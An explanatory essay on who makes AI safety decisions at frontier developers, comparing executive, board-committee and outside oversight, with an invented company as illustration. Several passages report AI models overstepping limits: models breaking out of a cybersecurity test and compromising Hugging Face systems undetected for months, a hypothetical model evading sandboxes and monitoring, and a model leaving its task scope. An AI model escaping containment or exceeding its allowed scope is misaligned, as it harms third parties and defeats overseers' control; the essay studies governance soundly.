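# Who answers for AI safety decisions: executives, boards, liability and trust

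## Background: what a safety decision is and who takes part in it

A safety decision is a choice to start, resume, limit, release or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a test of one, in light of the harm it could do. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable systems (frontier models), make these decisions throughout a model's life. They consider severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, a large automated cyberattack, or a system that its operators can no longer direct or shut down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

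The company has the final say on most of these choices. People disagree about who within the company should decide, and whether anyone outside should be able to overrule the decision.

### The decisions, from training to withdrawal

The first safety decisions concern training, since each long run needs approval to start and to restart after a pause. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. A month later, in *Towards safety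 cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

Testers then try to find out what the model can do. They sometimes switch off part of its protection, because a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what a skilled attacker could get out of it. Such a test can itself do damage. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models were running with safeguards reduced for this kind of testing when they broke out of a cybersecurity test in mid-2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

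Companies usually use a model internally before they sell it. This stage is easy to overlook because nothing reaches a customer, but staff may give the model access to code and infrastructure that no customer would. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described letting some staff use a model trained for long tasks, which revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

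The decision to release a model publicly draws the most attention. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which led the company to require stronger safeguards. A developer can also limit a release by starting with a small group of vetted users or blocking answers on certain subjects.

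After releasing a model, a company can still decide to restrict or withdraw it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, quotes the escalating steps in Anthropic's policy at the time, which were to block some responses, hand a risky subject to a weaker model, and, if such measures were not enough, take the model out of service and replace it. A company that has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) does not have these options, since it cannot recall the copies.

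These are the visible decisions. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that smaller, earlier choices can make it inevitable, such as which evaluations to run or which incidents to class as minor. Quite junior people may make those choices.

### Who takes part, and what each of them knows

Researchers and engineers know the model best. They see the raw outputs, the failed runs and the odd results that nobody has time to investigate. They decide how to run a test and can sometimes stop one, but they do not decide whether the model goes on sale. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026, a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

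Safety staff gather the results, compare them with the company's thresholds and recommend what to do. At OpenAI the senior body for this is the Safety Advisory Group. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Such teams are not permanent. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups.

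Executives know less about the tests but more about the launch date, the rivals, the contracts and the price of computing power. In most companies, they make the decision. Of the twelve safety policies that METR compared, OpenAI's assigns all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Microsoft's assigns them to executive officers or their delegates. Cohere's chief executive has delegated the decision to the chief scientist. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", but its members are four company officers, including the general counsel. In the passages METR quotes, only Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to the board of directors or its risk committee.

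Directors meet periodically and depend largely on what executives send them. They can question the chief executive and, as a last resort, replace them. Their usual role in individual releases is oversight, which may mean only reading about a decision after it has taken effect. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee does this work.

The company decides what outside reviewers, such as testing organisations, academics and government institutes, can see and for how long. Reviewers can disagree with the company, and sometimes do so publicly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

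### One release, followed up the chain

Larkfield, an invented company, has a model ready for launch. Its testers make 400 attempts to trick the model into helping with a toxic chemical, and it gives usable help in 9. Seven of those 9 come from a single trick, which one tester found two days before the deadline and had time to try only 40 times. The model gives usable help in 17.5% of the attempts with that trick and in about 0.6% of the other 360.

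| Reader | What reaches them |
|---|---|
| Testers | 9 failures in 400 attempts; 7 of them in 40 tries of a trick found at the last minute; more time would probably turn up variants |
| Safety lead | Safeguards held in 98% of attempts; one weakness under repair |
| Advisory group | Residual risk low; repair due two weeks after launch |
| Chief executive | Safeguards passed; one follow-up item |
| Board committee, a month later | Management completed the safety process before launch |

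Every line is true, but the average hid the 17.5% at the first step, and two steps later the timing of the repair was missing too. The chief executive could launch on Thursday or wait two weeks, and nothing on her page showed that she had this choice. A director would have had to guess that there was a hard question to ask.

Now suppose the trick spreads online in the first week and someone uses the model's help to hurt people. Responsibility means having the job of doing something. The testers were responsible for running the test, the safety lead for reporting it, and an engineer for making the repair. Accountability is the duty to explain the decision and bear consequences for it. The chief executive is accountable because she approved the launch, even though she delegated the work. The directors are accountable too, for how they supervised her. Legal liability is what a court or regulator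 can make someone pay or suffer. It may fall on the company alone, or on nobody if the victims cannot prove that the model's help made a difference. Directors can also face claims under the duty of oversight, a rule of Delaware company law that requires them to set up reporting on central risks and respond to warnings.

The three often don't all apply to the same person. A tester can do careless work without being accountable for the launch, and a chief executive can lose her job over a decision that no court would punish. Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish being answerable from being accountable. A record of who decided, and why, makes that person answerable, but they are accountable only if their explanation can lead to something, such as a correction or a sanction. If Larkfield's chief executive explains the launch to the board, but no consequence could have followed whatever she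 said, she has answered for it without being held to account.

The law often places duties on a legal entity, even though a person makes the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release. But for models in the European Union, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and its own directors oversee the severe risks.

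### Safety policies, risk reports and public benefit corporations

A safety policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a company's published rules for assessing and responding to severe risks. Most use capability thresholds. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance, tests for it, and commits to certain protections if a model has it. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The rule for Critical models had practical effect in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had committed to pausing development at the Critical level and cited concerns about Astra when it announced a two-week pause in AI training.

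All twelve policies in METR's comparison included some safeguards for released models and some arrangement for accountability, but nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

The first policy appeared in September 2023, when Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Sixteen companies agreed to publish policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without one. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety policy. Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its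 severe risks are acceptable.

California's law still leaves much of the content to each company, including the thresholds. Companies also revise their policies. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its main policy in August 2026 as its models approached or reached the policy's critical thresholds.

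A risk report applies the policy to actual models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, after its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Each report covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how well they work, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If the company argues that its model adds little danger because rivals' models pose similar danger anyway (the marginal risk argument), it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs.

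Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of an ordinary company work for the shareholders' benefit, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose stated in the company's charter and the interests of people the company affects. This legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in a given decision, but it does not require any particular balance. In Delaware, only shareholders who hold a minimum stake can sue over the balance directors choose.

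### What the company itself stands to lose

A safety decision can harm the company through regulatory action, liability, interrupted operations and loss of trust. California's law requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that fails to report can face regulatory action even if no model has hurt anyone. Damage to an outsider, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can lead to a liability claim. That incident also interrupted OpenAI's operations. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems afterwards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August. Loss of trust can begin among the staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked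 at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

Holding back a model interrupts a company's business immediately, while the fines, lawsuits and lost customers that could follow from releasing it may never come. People who disagree about who should decide partly disagree about who can be relied on to weigh a definite loss now against a possible one later.

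There are four main views on how AI safety decisions should be made. One is that executives should decide, under a safety policy that the company writes and publishes. Another is that a board committee should be able to stop a release that the executives want. A third is that outsiders, backed by law, should check the decision. The fourth is that the company should decide, with lawsuits and insurance making dangerous choices expensive.

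## The view that executives should decide under the company's own safety policy

Most frontier developers already let executives decide under the company's own safety policy. One argument for this is that executives can get information sooner. They can question researchers on the day a result comes in, while a director usually waits for a meeting and a regulator for a filing. The tests also change quickly. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it stopped specifying evaluations in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. The company still cannot say in much detail ahead of time which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to judge the results as they arrive.

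Executives can also act quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. It also began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. A court or legislature could hardly have responded to preliminary test results that quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it was following, also lets the leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

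Executives also allocate the engineers and computing power needed to build safeguards. A board or regulator can forbid a release, but it cannot easily build the safeguard that would make the release acceptable. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That capacity has to come from research or customers. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for both funding safeguards and making the final decision on releases.

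The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar position in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance from 2023. It recommends that an organisation's executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. This gives only limited support to the view that executives should decide, because they can take responsibility for decisions even if the board can veto them.

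### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out a procedure based on this view. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. Anthropic then asks staff to criticise the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders too. The drafters may revise the report in response but do not have to.

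The comments go to the decision-makers along with the report. At Larkfield, the invented company, a tester could have objected at this stage to the average that hid the weakness. The chief executive would then have received the objection even if the drafters had ignored it.

Next, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, review the report. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any training or release plans that depend on it. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

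The two of them send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approval. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of the directors. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the Trust has to consent.

Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every model, so it can launch a model between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve the relevant decisions. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis. But the policy does not require the same staff criticism and notice to the board for that analysis as for a risk report.

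### Why a marginal risk argument needs the board

The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic gives no reason in its policy for this exception to the rule on consent, but a simple calculation suggests one.

Suppose Larkfield and four rivals each sell a model that could help a poisoner, and there is a 10% chance that someone will succeed with one of the five models this year. If Larkfield withdrew its model, most would-be poisoners would switch to another, and the chance would fall only to 9.8%. Larkfield can truthfully argue that its model adds 0.2 percentage points, and each rival can argue the same about its own. Those five figures add up to one percentage point, which leaves nine points of the risk that no company has answered for.

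The argument could work just as well if the total risk were 50%, so it allows executives to proceed at a level of danger they would otherwise have to reject. It also depends on their opinion of competitors' safeguards, which they see only from outside and have a commercial reason to underrate. A trustee with no financial stake in the company does not have that reason.

The executives still have considerable influence over whether the exception applies. Someone has to judge whether the argument's role was "major" or minor, and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Directors could dispute that judgement when they received the report, but the decision would already have been made.

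If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies even partly on a marginal risk argument, its report must explain the benefits of continuing and how the comparison with rivals affected the assessment. It must also describe what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

### What changed about pausing alone

Marginal risk became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Until then, Anthropic had stood by its original commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

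The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using it or stealing its weights will not make attackers, probably including well-funded ones, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already applies to less dangerous models, extended to cover more uses. It hopes to meet the standard it recommends but will not commit to doing so alone.

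Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own produce a result none wants. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

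The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some cases involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or have already contributed to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own precautions match theirs. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" pausing, a possibility the company made explicit in an April revision.

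Both duties require good evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether they apply. Neither duty covers the hardest case, in which several companies are level and one is careless, because no company is clearly ahead and the competitors are not all safe. The policy would then allow Anthropic's executives to pause but not oblige them to.

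The old commitment was also meant to motivate the company's own staff. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes the original aim as creating "forcing functions". If a company has declared that it cannot safely train its next model without a certain safeguard, its staff have a strong reason to finish that safeguard. Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap of safety goals to create that motivation. It grades its own progress, but the goals are not hard commitments, and missing one does not stop a training run.

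GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding adequate protections elsewhere. It also noted that the new roadmaps and risk reports still rely largely on the company's own reporting. On balance, though, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep.

That is a fair defence of the candour, but it does not settle who should use the discretion the change created. The old policy determined, at least on paper, whether to proceed without adequate safeguards, while the new one leaves much more of that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

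### How other companies divide the decision

Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 leaves the final decision to executives, but it gives the board a different role. Both companies keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic says on its transparency page that its policy remains voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

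| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Subject experts, with comments from other staff | Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair the leadership appoints |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| What the board does | Receives the decision afterwards; must approve the risk report if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Reviews decisions through a committee; can reverse them |
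| Who changes the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides |

The two companies also limit the marginal risk argument differently. OpenAI's leadership could lower the safeguards it requires, without the board's prior approval, if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. But OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release rigorously and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic instead requires more people to agree. OpenAI's conditions give outsiders something more definite to check, but its executives decide whether the company has met them.

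Google DeepMind gives committees a larger role. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) A council makes it harder for one person to approve a model without scrutiny, though its members still work for the company.

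Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is closer to OpenAI's. Executive officers or their delegates make the decision. They receive test results from staff and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

All these arrangements depend on someone inside the company producing an assessment that executives would rather not read. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did much of that work. The Financial Times reported that the team was broken up at the end of July 2026.

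OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web, for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI did not dispute the Financial Times's report, also described in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, that senior staff in separate teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

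The reorganisation followed another in July. OpenAI was merging safety with research under one executive, and the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026).

A respectable argument for spreading safety work across teams is that a central risk team may write assessments of systems it did not build, and engineers may file the warnings without acting on them. A biologist who works beside the people training a model can learn of a problem sooner and help fix it. The Next Web noted that many security organisations had moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

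The argument against is that specialists can each miss a danger that spans their fields. In an example from OpenAI's own framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity lead might notice the hacking ability but not the autonomy. Someone has to consider both together, and if OpenAI's description is accurate, that person is now Jain.

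Independence is harder to preserve. A specialist who reports to a product's manager has to tell that manager to delay the product. OpenAI says the specialists report to the head of safety, which partly answers this objection. However, the merger in July put safety and research under the same executive, who may settle conflicts between them before they reach the chief executive. The public evidence does not show whether this has weakened any assessment. OpenAI slowed Astra about a week after the reported break-up, but it has not disclosed who made that decision.

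### Executives who accept the risk also gain from the release

The most serious objection to this arrangement is the conflict of interest. OpenAI described the reorganisation of its risk work as streamlining. At the time, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to The Next Web, its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. A chief executive in that position has strong reasons to want a successful launch, and under the policy the same person decides whether the launch is too dangerous.

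Astra is the best evidence that a policy can still hold executives to a costly decision. OpenAI held back the model because of what it might be able to do, which is how a capability threshold should work. The test results were preliminary, and Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI pointed out when it announced the slowdown.

The attack counts against the claim that executives should decide because they have the information. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and The Next Web reported that the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. Executives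 have only the information their company has chosen to collect, and a threshold cannot restrain them if nobody realises that a model is near it.

Even with Astra, the executives had considerable room for interpretation. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified any and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. In August the company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements.

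One reading is that the new requirements were the Critical standard, so OpenAI followed its rule. Another is that the rule required a full halt and OpenAI made only a partial one. Under the framework, the leadership decides which reading applies.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the conflict by giving other people information. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the possible recipients of a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these staff reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision from colleagues and directors. None of them gives an employee stop authority, and the July revision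 reduced the number of employees guaranteed to receive the unredacted report, which had previously gone to all staff with regular clearance.

Executives can also try to change the rules that bind them. Not all of Anthropic's amendments have loosened the policy. In April 2026 the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. But it also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July. That threshold determines when a model counts as "highly capable" and therefore when the remaining duties to delay can apply.

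The July revision made clear that the threshold is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors keep overall progress steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. The explanation is plausible, but a company that found the old threshold inconvenient would likely give the same one, and outsiders have little way to tell which reason led to the change.

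At Anthropic, the board had to approve those changes. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, announced in August 2026, faces fewer checks. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, so the new rules may well be stricter. But under the 2025 text, the leadership can adopt them once the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints, has made a recommendation. If the board thinks the new rules are too weak, it has to reverse them after they are adopted.

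## The view that a board committee should be able to stop a release

Supporters of a board veto want someone other than the chief executive to make the final decision on whether a release is safe enough, because the chief executive stands to gain from the launch. A company can pay directors a fixed fee regardless of launch dates, give them a legal duty to a public purpose, and let a small group of them overrule the chief executive. Executives would still run the tests, fund the safeguards and make the first decision. The directors would need to know enough to recognise a bad decision and have the power to stop it.

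A committee inside the company has some advantages over a regulator or a court. It can read confidential test results before a launch and meet within days. It does not have to prove a case to a judge, so a director who is uneasy about a result can ask for two more weeks even if the company has broken no rule. Executives who expect hard questions have a reason to fix a weakness before the meeting, but also a reason to leave it out of the documents they give the committee.

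OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried a version of this. OpenAI has a committee that can stop the release of a particular model, and Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of its directors. Both companies designed their current arrangements knowing what happened when OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and fired the chief executive.

### How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and took him back

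On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the formal authority to do this, since investors had no vote on its members. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

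OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it could not make the staff work for his successor. An AI company can lose much of its value in a week if its researchers leave, so they had an informal veto over the decision. The directors had also given little public explanation, which left employees with few reasons to side with them. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return set off the company's effort to restructure.

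The 2023 crisis is weaker evidence about a veto over releases. Employees who would resign over the loss of a chief executive might well accept a two-week delay to a launch, and the power to delay a model gives directors a less drastic option than dismissal. A long delay that threatened the value of employees' shares could still provoke the same revolt. The crisis shows only that a board's legal powers may not be enough.

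### What the attorneys general secured for the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in 2024. When Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that year, OpenAI listed Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, as fellow members. Altman later stepped down. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most*, reported that the committee had four members by November 2025. Kolter was chair, and the members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

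The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, and the Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

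OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching commitments. Under both, the board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so the chief executive is not entitled to launch a model just because it meets the safety policy.

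The California agreement also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

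Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They did add an outside party, the California attorney general, who can object if those powers are removed. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes under the agreement go to a court in San Francisco. But OpenAI doesn't need the attorney general's consent, so the Foundation's board could still narrow the committee's authority after giving notice.

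It is less clear how much power the committee has before a release. The agreements give it oversight of the development and deployment of models, but the strongest measure they mention is halting a release. That would come too late for a model that does damage during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The approval right may also cover training runs and tests, depending on the wording of the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring, noted that OpenAI had not published that wording.

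### What changes when directors may consider only the mission

The most unusual commitment is that, on safety and security issues, the company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The board may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have a duty to balance different interests, but that duty does not apply to these decisions.

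Suppose waiting two weeks for the repair would cost Larkfield, the invented company, $20 million in profit and cost the public $10 million in benefits from the model. Launching now would carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would do $50 billion of damage, of which Larkfield would have to pay $2 billion.

The expected damage from launching is $50 million, of which Larkfield expects to pay only $2 million. Waiting would reduce Larkfield's profit by $20 million and the benefits to the public by $10 million. A director who considers only shareholders would therefore launch, while one who considers only the public would wait.

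Now suppose the papers wrongly put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000. The calculated expected damage falls to $5 million, and the second director launches too. Her duty has removed the conflict of interest, but she is still relying on a wrong estimate.

The mission also leaves room for disagreement. Lévesque (2026) observed in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all profess to benefit humanity. A director who believes that humanity is safer with a careful company in the lead can vote for a risky launch on mission grounds alone. The mission can also give a director a reason to consider money. KPBS (2025) reported that the Foundation would hold about 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion. A director may not count a gain in the value of that stake as a shareholder's interest, but could argue that it will pay for grants that serve the mission.

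Someone must also decide which questions concern safety. Not For Private Gain reads the rule as covering everything the committee's members do in that role. Whether the rest of the company's board follows the rule depends largely on whether a question is presented as one of safety. If executives present a shorter testing period as a scheduling matter, directors may weigh the lost revenue without noticing that the rule applied. The rule also binds people only in their role as directors, so it covers Altman when he acts as a director but not a product manager who sets a launch date.

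### The two delays and the release of Astra

For a long time outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever used its powers. In October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

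Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

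This is the best evidence that the committee can affect a launch, and it weakens Weissman's objection. But Kolter did not identify the models or explain what worried the committee, at least in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays that were easy to accept. A veto is hardest to use when a launch is worth billions and a rival is about to release something similar, and it is unclear from the testimony whether either request came at such a moment.

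Astra came closer to that situation. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, that the committee has the final say on releasing new models such as Astra. On that account, the committee could have blocked Astra but let it go ahead.

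That does not show whether the members voted, what they read, or whether they demanded any of the new protections. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety. Directors can have good reasons to keep their discussions private, since test results may help attackers, but they could still publish the date of a decision and any conditions they attached.

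Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. The decision supports a board veto only if the committee forced it. If executives held the model back themselves, it is better evidence for leaving the choice with them.

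### Overlapping boards, part-time members and no visible staff

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI appointed another director. It credited OpenAI with keeping the committee's power to halt releases but doubted whether the committee was in a position to use that power well.

One reason was that nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, with Kolter the only exception. The people who were supposed to supervise the company for the Foundation were therefore mostly supervising themselves. This matters for the committee because the Foundation's board can change the committee's authority and decides whether to give up the special class of shares through which the Foundation controls the company.

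Six of the ten directors on the board, which is meant to be indifferent to profit, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo, who was on the committee when Kolter joined, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. A customer may want OpenAI to prosper and to release its next model soon, even though it doesn't necessarily want a dangerous model and may be the first to suffer if one fails.

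The committee's members also work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were mainly to make grants and run operations. It had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

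The committee's own staff matter because, without them, directors learn about a model from the people who want to release it. At Larkfield, a single analyst working for the committee could have asked how the nine failures were distributed and found that seven came from one trick. A professor or retired general with a few hours before a meeting might ask the same question, but would have to rely on the company for the answer.

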